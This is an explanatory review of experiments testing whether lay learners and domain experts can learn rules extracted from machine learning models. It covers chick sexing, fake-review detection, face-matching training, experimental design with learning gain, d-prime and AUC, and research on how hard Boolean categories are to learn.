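# Can people learn rules extracted from machine learning models? Experiments with lay learners and domain experts

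## From a model's rule to a person who can use it

A machine learning model learns patterns from data or from repeated play of a game, and on some tasks it classifies or decides better than people do. Researchers can sometimes turn part of what the model relies on into an *extracted rule* that a person can read or look at, such as an if-then statement, a visual feature, a category or a strategy. Experiments in psychology, computer science and medicine test whether people can learn an extracted rule and apply it without the model. Some participants are *lay learners*, who have no training in the rule's domain. Others are *domain experts*, who work or compete in the domain professionally, such as chess grandmasters or doctors who read retinal photographs.

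### Chick sexing

The idea that a short statement might replace long practice is older than these models. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, studied a job that hatcheries considered extraordinarily hard to learn. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on feed, but a newly hatched male looks almost exactly like a female. Professional sexers turn out the chick's vent and look at the "bead", a pinhead-sized structure, for about half a second. They sort around 1,000 chicks an hour at over 98% accuracy. The professionals in the study said they took 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best. They had learned by sexing live chicks, which experts then checked, and none recalled a simple diagram from their training. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, notes that expert sexers often claim to have no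 idea how they decide.

Biederman and Shiffrar watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area on 18 published pictures. Carlson showed them where to look, but the researchers noticed for themselves that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

To test the rule, they asked 36 students and academics with no experience of the task to sort the 18 pictures, nine of each sex, without telling them which answers were right. Half of the group then spent about a minute reading a sheet that described where the bead lies and which shapes to look for. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% on a second pass through the pictures in a new order, while the accuracy of participants who had no sheet went from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals, with an average of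 24 years in the job, scored 72%. Across the pictures, the correlation between the novices' scores and the professionals' rose from .21 to .82, so the instructed novices tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals.

The comparison with the professionals favors the novices. The pictures show rare and difficult types, and sexers normally handle a live bird, whose bead they can squeeze to see its shape better. Weighting each picture by how often its type occurs in commercial flocks raises the professionals' score to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals on the job. The study also had no *held-out items* (test cases that did not appear in training). Participants judged the same 18 pictures twice, and the rule came from those pictures. The instructed and uninstructed groups studied at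 different universities, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gain of more than 20 points after a minute's reading.

A trained model can't point at the bead or confirm a sketch, as Carlson could, so researchers have to infer what it uses from its behaviour or internal workings. They have begun to study human experts in a similar way. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes language models that infer experts' unspoken knowledge from their decisions and put it into words for novices.

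### The steps from model to professional

Before a machine-derived rule improves a professional's decisions, researchers have to extract it from the model, check it against data, present it to people and train them to use it. The learners then have to apply it to new cases without help, and professionals have to use it in their work. Part of the rule or its benefit can be lost at each step.

Making a network's rules readable usually loses some detail. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews methods for networks that pass numbers forward through layers of simple units. Some methods treat the network as a black box and describe its outputs in terms of its inputs. Others derive rules for individual units and combine them. A typical rule is "if features 1 and 5 are present and feature 2 is absent, choose class 1". The network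 itself works with continuous quantities, and *ERIC* (2020), a paper on image-processing networks, attributes the usual trade-off between readability and exactness to the information lost when a method divides those quantities into steps. *NN2Rules* (2022) shows this trade-off within a single method. Its full list of rules always agrees with the network, while a shorter list is easier to understand but agrees less often and is slightly less accurate.

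Checking a model's pattern against data can show that the pattern is wrong, or that it holds only in the setting it came from. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels. Half were genuine, and half were invented by paid online workers who had never stayed at the hotels. In the model, the word "Chicago" counts as a sign of deception. Lai and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that someone imagining a stay names the city, while a guest would name particular places. But the pattern comes from reviews of 20 hotels in one city, and the people who invented the fake ones had no motive beyond a small payment, so it might fail on a malicious review of a hotel in Denver.

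A model's rule loses more detail when it is presented to people. One of the two models that Lai and colleagues used adds up a small positive or negative weight for every word in a review. Participants saw either ten example reviews with the ten most important words highlighted, or a list of guidelines, such as that deceptive reviews contain more superlatives. That guideline gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so readers have to guess how many superlatives are too many. People also did better with tutorials and explanations from this simple word-weighting model than with those from a deep network called BERT, even though BERT was more accurate on test reviews (90.9% versus 86.3%).

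After these tutorials, participants with no on-screen help reached about 60% accuracy. They did better than the untrained group but scored about 25 points below the models. Lai and colleagues suspect that the patterns were too complicated for people to apply on their own.

Another experiment tests only the steps after extraction. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work by Warren and colleagues, who taught lay people to predict blood alcohol content. The "model" was the Widmark equation, a known formula that also determined the correct answers, so there could be no extraction errors. On new cases, participants who had seen counterfactual explanations (what would have had to differ for the answer to change) scored 63.6%, those who had seen causal explanations 61.4%, and a control group 59.0%. Even with an exact rule, the better group scored less than five points above the control group,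 and the shortfall must come from how people learned or applied the rule.

Professionals face additional difficulties in using a rule. They may already know it under another name, have habits that conflict with it, or have no time to apply it at work.

### Fidelity, validity, learnability and usability

*Fidelity* is how closely an extracted rule reproduces the model's own outputs. *Validity* is how well it predicts the true answer. El Mekkaoui and colleagues make the same distinction but call validity "accuracy". They also list "comprehensibility", which researchers in that field measure by counting rules and conditions. *Learnability* is whether people, after limited training, can apply the rule to new cases without help. Counting rules and conditions can't establish this. A rule is *psychologically usable* if people can learn it, remember it and apply it well enough to improve their own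 decisions.

To see how the four differ, suppose a model learned to sex chicks from photographs taken at one hatchery. Its owners then move it to another hatchery with different lighting, where it sexes only 50 of every 100 chicks correctly. Untrained people get 60 right.

| Invented rule | Agrees with the model | Right about the sex | Can people learn it? | Do their decisions improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
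| 400 conditions on the brightness of single pixels | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 | No | No |
| A formula over 40 measurements, each to a hundredth of a millimetre | 50 of 100 | 96 of 100 | No | No |
| "A chick with an even tray number is male" | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | Yes | No |
| "A round bead means male, a flat or pointed one female" | 50 of 100 | 84 of 100 | Yes | Yes |

The pixel rule has only fidelity, the formula has only validity, and the tray-number rule has only learnability. No rule can have only usability, because a usable rule must be one that people can learn and that is right more often than they already are, though it doesn't need fidelity. Usability also depends on the user. The bead rule helps a novice who starts at 60%, but a sexer who is right 98% of the time would do worse if she followed it instead of her own judgement.

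When the model is good, a rule's fidelity and validity constrain each other. Suppose there are two categories, the model is right on a share *a* of cases, and the rule agrees with the model on a share *f*. The rule is then right on at least *a* + *f* − 1 of the cases and at most 1 − |*a* − *f*|. If both shares are 90%, the rule's validity could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, so the rule still needs to be checked against data.

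### What does not count as learning the rule

People can find an explanation convincing and learn nothing from it, so quality ratings are weak evidence that an explanation teaches. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had language models write explanations of a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits, and had other language models grade them. The grading models rated these explanations higher than hand-made templates that had taught people successfully in earlier studies. In the trial with human learners, the machine-written explanations helped no more than studying without an explanation, while short explanations by experts helped the participants who had started out stronger. Because the raters were language models, the result is more direct evidence about automatic grading than about what people find persuasive. The measure that matters is the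 *learning gain*, the mean performance of people who were taught the rule minus that of comparable people who learned without it.

Predicting the model's output is a different skill. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reviewed 32 papers that report experiments with people and found that every measure of understanding concerned one of three things: the true answer *f*(*x*) for a case *x*, the model's answer *g*(*x*), or the model's errors, the cases where the two differ. A participant who can predict the model's output has learned *g*, including any mistakes the model makes. Chen and colleagues argue that explanations drawn from the model can improve a person's grasp of *g*, but cannot improve her grasp of *f* or of the errors unless she brings some relevant intuition about the task. This theoretical result depends on their assumptions, and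 their experiments support the importance of intuition without testing the theorem directly. Still, it seems right that a learner who knows nothing about hotels or lying cannot tell which of the model's cues to distrust.

Better performance with the model's advice on the screen doesn't demonstrate learning either. When Lai and colleagues left help on display during the test, accuracy went above 70%, but that figure measures the person and the display together. Most research on AI advice measures this kind of joint performance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 such studies and found that a typical one ran for a single session, with a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 gave feedback in any condition. Explanations tended to go with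 better joint performance in conditions with feedback, and with worse joint performance in conditions without it. No study varied feedback experimentally, so this link is only a correlation. Because the outcome is still joint performance, it also can't show what participants could do on their own the next day.

The rules discussed so far are about the world, such as how to recognize a male chick or a false review. People find it hard to learn rules about when a model errs, too. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) used selected examples to teach online workers where a question-answering model went wrong, but only around half of the workers identified the region of error.

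### Two meanings of transfer, and why lay people come first

Psychologists call the use of earlier learning in a new context "transfer". *Transferable XAI* (2026) cites the psychologist Thorndike's conclusion that transfer depends on elements the two tasks share. It also warns that both too little and too much transfer do harm, the latter because people apply an old explanation to cases it does not fit. In *task transfer*, the same person uses a learned rule on a different kind of problem. Ai and colleagues tested for it by training participants on electrical circuits and then giving them problems about blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists.

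*Transfer to experts* means that a finding made with lay learners also holds for domain experts; it doesn't involve a second task. The question comes up often because researchers usually test lay people first. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) explains why. In "application-grounded" evaluation, people such as doctors carry out all or part of the real task. In "human-grounded" evaluation, people carry out a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Simplified tasks suit lay participants, who are more numerous and cost less than highly trained experts. "Functionally-grounded" evaluation involves no people and relies on a proxy such as the number of conditions in a rule. Lai and colleagues chose hotel reviews partly because online workers are a fair stand-in for the public that reads reviews, but not for judges who set bail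 or doctors who diagnose.

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match the claim to the type of evaluation. They also suggest that lay learners and experts may differ, because experience changes the units in which people organise information, and experts may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. A rule simplified for lay learners may therefore leave out what a professional would look for. The chick study can't show whether its own rule helps the two groups differently, because only novices read the instruction sheet. The professionals sorted the pictures without it, so we don't know whether a minute's reading would have raised their score of 72%.

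## How a learning experiment tests an extracted rule

The chick study compared people who had read a rule with people who had not. Experiments on rules from machine learning models make the same comparison, with more steps and stricter controls. Their standard comes from the AI researcher Donald Michie, who in 1988 called a learning system "ultra-strong" only if it teaches people what it has learned and so raises their performance above what they could reach by studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that researchers can only find out whether a system meets this standard by testing people.

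Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, gave the learning gain a formula:

E_ex = (mean score of people taught by the machine) − (mean score of people who studied examples alone)

Ai and colleagues call what the machine teaches beneficial if E_ex is above zero and harmful if it is below. In their trial, explanations of the most complicated strategy lowered scores. Their later work on electrical circuits adds that the two groups must be non-overlapping random samples of similar size, and that participants may not look back at the examples or the explanation during the test. Success then requires E_ex to be positive and to pass a statistical test. Scores can give partial credit. In the circuit study, participants chose a test to run on a faulty circuit, and each choice scored between 0 and 1 depending on how far it would narrow down the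 location of the fault.

### From pre-test to delayed test

A pre-test shows what people can do before training. If they already do well, even an excellent rule can't help them much. Ai and Muggleton's group ran into this problem when they taught a machine-learned strategy for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) to undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and online workers. They found no consistent effect, which they blamed on the adults' familiarity with the game and on explanations that were too complex for the younger pupils.

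Ai and colleagues therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the "Island Game", in which players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but players are less likely to notice. The researchers also analysed only people whose pre-test scores lay within one standard deviation of the mean, which left out those who were already good and those who were struggling with the interface. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports a similar filter, which kept the 79 of 124 online participants who scored between about 49% and 82% on a separate screening test. Filters like these make an effect easier to detect, but the result may not hold for people outside the middle range of performance.

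During training, both groups should work through the same cases and see the same answers. In the Island Game experiment, both groups chose between two moves in each of nine positions and then learned which was right. The taught group also saw a written explanation and a marked-up board.

The post-test uses held-out items, so that people can't succeed by remembering answers from training. It gives no feedback, because both groups could learn from it during the test, and the control group might catch up. Post-test items differ a good deal in how new they are. In the Island Game, the 15 post-test positions were rotated and flipped versions of the 15 pre-test positions. Both groups had seen the same pre-test positions, so exposure alone can't explain a gap between the groups, but fresh positions would have made a stronger test.

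In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021) taught novices to judge whether two photographs show the same stranger by concentrating on the ears and on marks such as scars and freckles. This rule came from a study of professional facial examiners rather than a model, but the design would work equally well for a machine-derived rule. The test photographs in the first experiment came from the same collection that the researchers had used to work out the rule, so the rule might have depended on how those pictures were taken. They therefore ran a second experiment with two other collections. The rule helped with clear studio portraits, but it did not reliably improve overall accuracy on the other collection, where one photograph in each pair was of low quality.

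A delayed test checks whether people still remember the rule days or weeks after learning it. Neither the Island Game experiment nor the face experiments included one. They can show that people learned something within a session, but a psychologically usable rule also has to be remembered later.

A test of task transfer checks whether people have learned something more general than a response to how the training items look. Someone who fails on a different task may still have learned the rule for the original one. In the circuit study, Ai and colleagues gave the circuit problems first, then the water-pipe and list problems in random order so that practice or tiredness would not favour either type. A narrower test keeps the task and changes the material. Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022), in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, gave people the advice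 about ears and facial marks in under two minutes and found that it also helped them match faces in surgical-style masks.

### Why one group before and after is not enough

A simpler experiment that tests one group before and after teaching it the rule can't show whether the rule changed the scores, because scores can change for other reasons. People can get used to the task or tire of it, and the second test may be easier. They may also learn from the examples alone. If researchers recruit people because they scored badly, some of them were merely unlucky on the first test and will do better on the second even without the rule.

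Careful test design solves part of this problem. Towler and colleagues split each test into two equally difficult halves and varied which half people took first. Even so, a group whose training had nothing to do with faces fell from 79% to 76% on the studio portraits. Because scores can go down as well as up without relevant training, a before-and-after comparison may understate or exaggerate a rule's benefit.

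A second group that goes through the same procedure without the rule experiences the same drift. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, because people who are talented, motivated or have advantages nobody thought to measure are equally likely to end up in either. Statistical tests can estimate how large a gap between the groups chance alone would produce.

Randomly assigned groups can still differ before training, especially when they are small. In the first face experiment, which had 20 students per group, the control group started ahead by chance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 before training and 0.85 after, while the group that learned the rule went from 0.83 to 0.88. The rule group's advantage is 0.03 if we compare only final scores, but 0.07 if we compare changes. The formula for E_ex uses only final scores, which is fair on average, but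 the pre-test helps when the groups start at different levels.

Dropout can undo the benefits of random assignment. If the people who leave one group are weaker or less patient than those who leave the other, the remaining groups differ for reasons unrelated to the rule. When the Island Game researchers tested students at the University of Bamberg, several left during the experiment. Of the 13 who remained, nine had received explanations and four had not. The filter on pre-test scores reduced these groups to seven people and two.

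### What each control group rules out

A learning gain rules out different rival explanations depending on what the control group does. Every group in the table takes the same tests as the people who learn the machine's rule.

| What the control group gets | If taught people do better, this is not the reason | This could still be the reason |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Practice with the test, or an easier second test | The examples taught them |
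| The same examples and answers, without the rule | Learning from the examples alone | Any advice would have made people look harder |
| The same examples and a false rule of equal length | More reading, more effort or higher expectations | The false rule misled the control group |
| The same examples and a human expert's rule | Having a competent rule of any origin | One rule was better written than the other |

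E_ex compares people taught the rule with an *examples-only control*, a group that sees the same training cases and correct answers but not the rule. This is a harder test than a comparison with untrained people, because people often work out part of a pattern for themselves. An experiment on retinal photographs, described later, had no control that could show how much of the improvement came from the rule.

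If the control group sees only examples, the taught group still has more to read and perhaps more reason to try. The face experiments therefore compared the accurate course with two others. One covered conflict resolution, and the other wrongly advised people to rely on the mouth and the shape of the face, which are poor guides to identity. The misleading course showed the same graph of useful features as the accurate one, but with the labels reversed. In the second experiment, which 121 online workers completed, all three courses took a median of about five and a half minutes.

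| Course | Before, studio portraits | After | Said the course had improved their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears and facial marks | 81% | 86% | 91% |
| Mouth and face shape | 81% | 74% | 86% |
| Conflict resolution | 79% | 76% | 31% |

Nearly everyone who learned a rule about faces believed it had helped, whether the rule was good or false, so confidence can't explain the difference in accuracy between those two groups. After training, people with the good rule were 12 points more accurate than people with the false rule and 10 points more accurate than the neutral conflict-resolution group. The false rule made people less accurate, which accounts for part of the 12-point gap, so measuring how much the good rule helped also requires a comparison with the neutral group.

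The belief ratings are also a reason not to judge training by asking people whether it worked. In 2019 Towler and other researchers evaluated four professional courses in face identification with more than 200 trainees. UNSW's *The six-minute training hack that can improve face recognition skills* (2021) reports that they found little evidence that the courses improved accuracy, although 93% of the trainees thought their skills had improved.

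If people do as well with a human expert's rule as with the model's, the model has added nothing to teaching, however well its rule works. The expert must write the rule without having seen the model's. The expert-written explanations in the circuit study don't meet that condition, because the experts based them on the same machine-learned programs as the automatic explanations, so the study compares two ways of explaining one strategy. Both groups with explanations also saw highlights on the circuit diagrams that the examples-only group did not. If only the highlights had mattered, the group with automatic explanations should have gained from them too, but it did not.

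### Putting people and a model on one scale

Proportion correct is the simplest measure, but it mixes the ability to tell two categories apart with a preference for one of the answers. In a hypothetical example, Anna and Ben judge whether scans show a disease, and half of the scans do. Anna calls 69% of the diseased scans and 31% of the healthy ones diseased, so she is right 69% of the time. Ben prefers to answer "diseased" and does so for 98% of the diseased scans and 85% of the healthy ones. He is right only 56.5% of the time, yet he separates the two kinds of scan about as well as Anna does.

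The measure *d′* ("d-prime") separates ability from preference. Researchers assume that each item makes an impression of some strength on the observer, and that these strengths are normally distributed within each category, with the same spread. *d′* is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it by converting the rate of correct "diseased" answers and the rate of false alarms into positions on a standard normal curve, then subtracting the second from the first. Anna and Ben both have a *d′* of about 1.

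This matters for rules about what to look for. In the face experiments, the advice about ears and marks improved accuracy only on pairs that showed different people, so it might just have led people to answer "different" more often. Towler and colleagues checked this with an analysis of this type and attributed the benefit to better discrimination.

Another solution is a *two-alternative forced choice*, in which a person sees one item from each of two categories and picks the one that belongs to a named category. Guessing gives an average score of 50%. Ben's habit of answering "diseased" can't affect his score, because he has to choose between two scans. He might still prefer the left-hand one, so researchers randomize the sides.

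Forced choice also allows a direct comparison with a classifier. A typical classifier gives each item a score, and its users call items above a chosen cutoff positive. As *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004) explains, the ROC curve plots the share of positives that the classifier catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags at each cutoff. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all cutoffs. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) showed radiologists why the AUC equals expected accuracy in a forced choice.

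To see why, start with the cutoff above every score and lower it gradually. Whenever it passes a positive item, the curve moves up. Whenever it passes a negative item, the curve moves one step to the right, at a height equal to the share of positives that scored higher than that negative. The area under the curve adds up these steps. It is therefore the share of all positive–negative pairs in which the positive item has the higher score. Now give the classifier a forced choice and let it pick the item with the higher score. It is right on exactly those pairs, and on half of any ties if it settles them by tossing a coin. In symbols, with *X*₁ as the score of a random positive item and *X*₀ as that of a random negative one:

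AUC = P(*X*₁ > *X*₀) + ½ P(*X*₁ = *X*₀)

The argument holds however the scores are distributed, and it also applies to human ratings. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 brain scans from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Pairing each of the 58 normal scans with each of the 51 abnormal ones makes 2,958 pairs. Counting one point for each pair that the ratings put in the right order and half a point for each tie gives 2,642 points, so the AUC is 2,642/2,958, or 0.893. This is also the reader's predicted score if they had to pick the abnormal scan from each pair, although they never saw two scans side by side.

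If the scores do follow two normal distributions with equal spread, *d′* also gives the proportion correct in a forced choice (PC). The difference between a positive and a negative score then has a mean of *d′* and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two scores add. The choice is right whenever that difference is above zero, so:

PC = Φ(*d′*/√2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If people judge one item at a time, with equally common categories and the best cutoff, their accuracy is Φ(*d′*/2). An AUC of 0.80 implies a *d′* of 1.19, which gives 80% accuracy in a forced choice but about 72% on single items. Comparing people's accuracy on single items with a model's AUC would therefore make the people look worse than they are.

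### A worked example

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80 at telling two categories of image apart. Researchers extract a rule from it and randomly assign people to study examples with or without the rule. Everyone then makes 100 forced choices between new images. People who studied the rule average 68% correct, while the control group, which studied only the examples, averages 56%.

The learning gain is 68 − 56 = 12 percentage points. The model is 30 points better than guessing and the taught people are 18 points better, so they achieved 18/30, or 60%, of the model's advantage over guessing.

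| | Forced-choice accuracy | *d′* | Share of the model's above-chance advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 1.19 | 100% |
| People taught the rule | 68% | 0.66 | 60% |
| Examples-only control | 56% | 0.21 | 20% |

The control group reached 20% without the rule, so the rule added only 40%. The share also depends on the scale, since in units of *d′* the taught group reached 56% of the model's level. If both groups had scored 52% in a pre-test, comparing only the taught group's scores before and after would have put the rule's effect at 16 points instead of 12.

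The scores of a person whose true accuracy is *p* will vary between tests of *n* trials with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 68% and 100 trials, that is 4.7 points. With only one taught person, the 95% range for her true accuracy would run from about 59% to 77%, and her share of the model's advantage could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The difference between her score and one control participant's would have a standard error of 6.8 points, so a 12-point difference could easily be due to chance.

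Comparing groups gives a much more precise estimate of the learning gain. With 40 people in each group, and true abilities that vary within a group by a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error falls to about 2.1 points and the 95% range is roughly 8 to 16 points. More participants won't help if the test images happen to suit the rule, because everyone sees the same images. The model's AUC is also an estimate. Hanley and McNeil calculate a standard error of 0.032 for their 109 scans. If the true AUC in our example were 0.77 or 0.83, the taught people's share would be 67% or 55%, respectively.

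### What a positive or null result means

A positive learning gain, measured against the true answers with a suitable control, is good evidence that teaching the rule helped people on items like those in the test. It doesn't show that the rule is true. A rule can work because of a regularity specific to one collection of images, which is why the face researchers moved to new collections after their first experiment. People may also misread a rule and succeed by using a different cue that the rule led them to notice.

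A positive result also does not show that the model uses the rule. The advice about ears and facial marks improved people's accuracy even though it did not come from a model. Matching the model's score is weak evidence too, because two observers can both be right 80% of the time and make their mistakes on different items. To find out what the model relies on, researchers have to examine the model, for example by altering the feature in an image and checking whether the output changes.

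A null result is harder to interpret. The rule may be too difficult for people, or the explanation may have been poor, the training too short or the test too easy. The experiment may also have been too small. If the example above had produced a gain of 3 points with the same standard error, the 95% range would run from about −1 to 7. This range would exclude a gain of 12 points but not a useful gain of 5.

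In the circuit study, neither the expert-written nor the automatic explanations had a significant effect across all 144 participants analysed. Ai and colleagues found a benefit from the expert-written ones when they looked only at the 56 participants who had done well on their first problem. On circuits, this benefit was large, at about one standard deviation. So at least some people could learn the strategy, and the automatic explanations may have failed because they were longer and wordier. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and performance on a single problem is a crude measure of ability. A new trial could test the idea by recruiting stronger performers from the start and randomly assigning them one kind of explanation or the other.

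## What makes a rule hard for people to learn

A valid rule can fail to produce a learning gain because it is too hard for people to learn. Psychologists have studied this difficulty using invented categories of simple shapes, so that they control every feature and no participant knows the categories in advance. Most later work builds on an experiment that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published in 1961.

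### Six ways to divide eight shapes

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins used objects that varied in three features, such as shape, colour and size, each with two values. Participants learned to sort the eight possible objects into two categories of four, which can be done in 70 ways. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues explain in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (1994) that each of these ways has one of six basic structures, because it makes no logical difference which physical feature plays which role. The table shows three of the six.

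| Object | Type I | Type II | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small black square | A | A | A |
| Large black square | A | A | B |
| Small white square | A | B | B |
| Large white square | A | B | A |
| Small black triangle | B | B | B |
| Large black triangle | B | B | A |
| Small white triangle | B | A | A |
| Large white triangle | B | A | B |

In Type I, only shape matters. Type II depends on shape and color. Black squares and white triangles belong to A. Type VI depends on all three features, and changing any one of them moves an object to the other category. Types III, IV and V are one-feature rules with exceptions. In Type V, for example, squares belong to A and triangles to B, except that the large white square belongs to B and the large white triangle to A.

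People found Type I easiest, followed by Type II. Types III, IV and V were harder and roughly equal, and Type VI was hardest. The 1961 experiment had only six participants, so Nosofsky and colleagues repeated it with 120 students, who each learned two of the six types. The students sorted one object at a time and saw the right answer after each choice. They stopped once they had made no errors in four consecutive rounds of eight objects, or after 400 trials. The order of difficulty was the same, with students needing on average 44 trials for Type I, 85 for Type II and more than 190 for Type VI.

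Surprisingly, people found Type II easier than Types III to V. If they judged each object only by its resemblance to earlier ones, Type II would be harder, because its categories contain objects that look quite different, such as black squares and white triangles. Shepard and his co-authors suggested that people learn which features to pay attention to. With Type II they can ignore size, but with Types III to V they have to watch all three features.

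In these experiments, people had to discover the category from examples, whereas researchers who teach an extracted rule usually state it. Stating the rule can help a lot. In Type VI, every member of category A has an even number of the features "triangle", "white" and "large", counting zero as even, and someone who is told this can sort all eight objects immediately. The experiments may therefore overstate how hard a rule is once somebody has explained it. They may also understate how hard rules are for larger sets of objects. Only four of the 40 students who attempted Type VI failed to master it in 400 trials, but eight objects are few enough to memorize, and memorizing them would not help with held-out items.

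### The length of the shortest formula

Feldman proposed in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) that a category's difficulty depends on its complexity, which is the length of the shortest logical formula that describes it. The formula may use "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the number of times it mentions a feature. "Black and square, or white and square" mentions features four times but means the same as "square", so its complexity is 1. "Black and square, or white and triangle" can't be shortened, so its complexity is 4.

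The next table states Feldman's formulas in words and lists his values beside the error rates from the 1994 experiment. Those rates are averages over 400 trials, calculated as if students who had mastered a category made no more errors.

| Type | Members of category A | Feldman's complexity | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | 1 | 1.0% |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 4 | 3.2% |
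| III | Squares that are not both white and large, plus the large black triangle | 6 | 6.1% |
| IV | Squares that are not both white and large, plus the small black triangle | 6 | 6.5% |
| V | Squares that are not both white and large, plus the large white triangle | 6 | 7.5% |
| VI | Triangles that are white or large but not both, and squares that are both or neither | 10 | 14.3% |

The match is very close. Feldman then tested 41 types of category with three or four features. Participants saw pictures of "amoebas" that differed in their nuclei, with members of an invented species in one half of the screen and non-members in the other. After 10 to 20 seconds the pictures disappeared, and participants had to say which amoebas belonged to the species. Accuracy fell as the shortest formula for the category grew longer. People also learned the same division more easily when the species was the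 smaller group than when it was the larger one.

Formula length and this labelling effect together explained only about half of the variation in accuracy. The fit was poorer for categories with four features. This is a concern for extracted rules because most models use far more than four.

The original six types also pose a problem. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, showed that some of them have shorter formulas than Feldman had found, and that the corrected lengths no longer predict the order of difficulty. For example, the members of Type III are the small squares and the large black shapes, a description that mentions features only four times. That makes its formula as short as Type II's, yet students made almost twice as many errors on Type III. Perhaps they never found the shorter description and instead learned a rule about squares, with exceptions.

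The measure also depends on which words the formula may use. Category A in Type IV contains every object with at least two of the features "square", "black" and "small". This rule is short in English, but a formula limited to "and", "or" and "not" has to spell out the combinations.

People may favour short formulas without always finding the shortest one. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) built this idea into Rational Rules, a statistical model that gives shorter rules a higher probability before any examples are seen. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on 10,000 categories drawn from that model. They then gave it nine labelled objects from an older experiment and had it classify all 16 possible objects. Its answers explained 95% of the variation in people's answers. A network without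 this training gave every object the same probability after the same nine examples. A preference for short rules is enough to reproduce people's judgements in this task, but neural networks don't automatically have one, so researchers can't assume that a network that works well has learned something short.

### Features that people can attend to separately

Formula length doesn't reflect what the features look like. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, taught the same six types to 288 students, but replaced the shapes with patches of colour that varied in hue, brightness and saturation. People can easily judge an object's shape while ignoring its size, but find it much harder to judge a colour's saturation while ignoring its brightness.

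With colours, the order from easiest to hardest became I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Type II lost its advantage and was now significantly harder than Types III and IV. The formulas were the same as before, so their length can't explain the change. The new order makes sense if Type II is easy only when people can ignore the irrelevant feature. Nosofsky and Palmeri caution that some other difference between the experiments might contribute, because students learned every type more slowly with colours than others had with shapes.

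The same contrast appears in categories whose features vary by degree. Suppose faces differ in how feminine and how angry they look. If club A consists of the feminine faces, it is a *rule-based* category, because people can judge one feature and put the rule into words. If a face belongs to club A when its femininity outweighs its anger, psychologists call the club an *information-integration* category. Learners have to combine the two features before deciding, and the features have no common unit. A person can state the definition and still be unable to classify a face near the boundary.

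Soto and Ashby (2019), in *Novel representations that support rule-based categorization are acquired on-the-fly during category learning*, review several differences between learning rule-based categories and learning categories that require combining features. People learn rule-based categories faster, depend less on immediate feedback, and can more easily apply what they have learned to unfamiliar items. The best training may also differ. Spiering and Ashby (2008), in *Initial Training with Difficult Items Facilitates Information-Integration but not Rule-Based Category Learning*, found that starting with the hardest examples helped only when people had to combine features.

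### Learning a feature that has no name

Some extracted features have no name, and untrained people can't pick them out. Soto and Ashby tested whether people could learn a rule about such a feature. They gradually morphed one unfamiliar male face into another, choosing pairs that did not differ in any easily described way. They then blended two of these morphs, so that the faces varied along two unnamed dimensions. In earlier tests, untrained people could not attend to one dimension and ignore the other.

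In the first experiment, students sorted the faces into two clubs and learned after each choice whether they were right. Only one dimension determined the club. One group had already practised with that dimension for three sessions of 648 trials each, while another had never seen it. After 576 more trials, both groups sorted new faces without feedback. The new faces varied along the same relevant dimension and an unfamiliar irrelevant one.

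Neither group's accuracy fell significantly on the new faces, although Soto and Ashby had expected only the practised group to do well. A third group, which had learned to combine gender and emotion, lost significantly more accuracy than either group with the unnamed dimension. The beginners therefore seemed to have learned that dimension during training and used it as a rule.

Because this null result was weak evidence, Soto and Ashby also looked for a positive effect of brief practice. One group trained for 40 to 50 minutes and a control group did not. Both groups then learned a harder task, in which they saw a face, waited five seconds and said whether it belonged to a particular club. The trained group answered about 80% of trials correctly in the first block and close to 90% in the second. The control group learned more slowly and never quite caught up.

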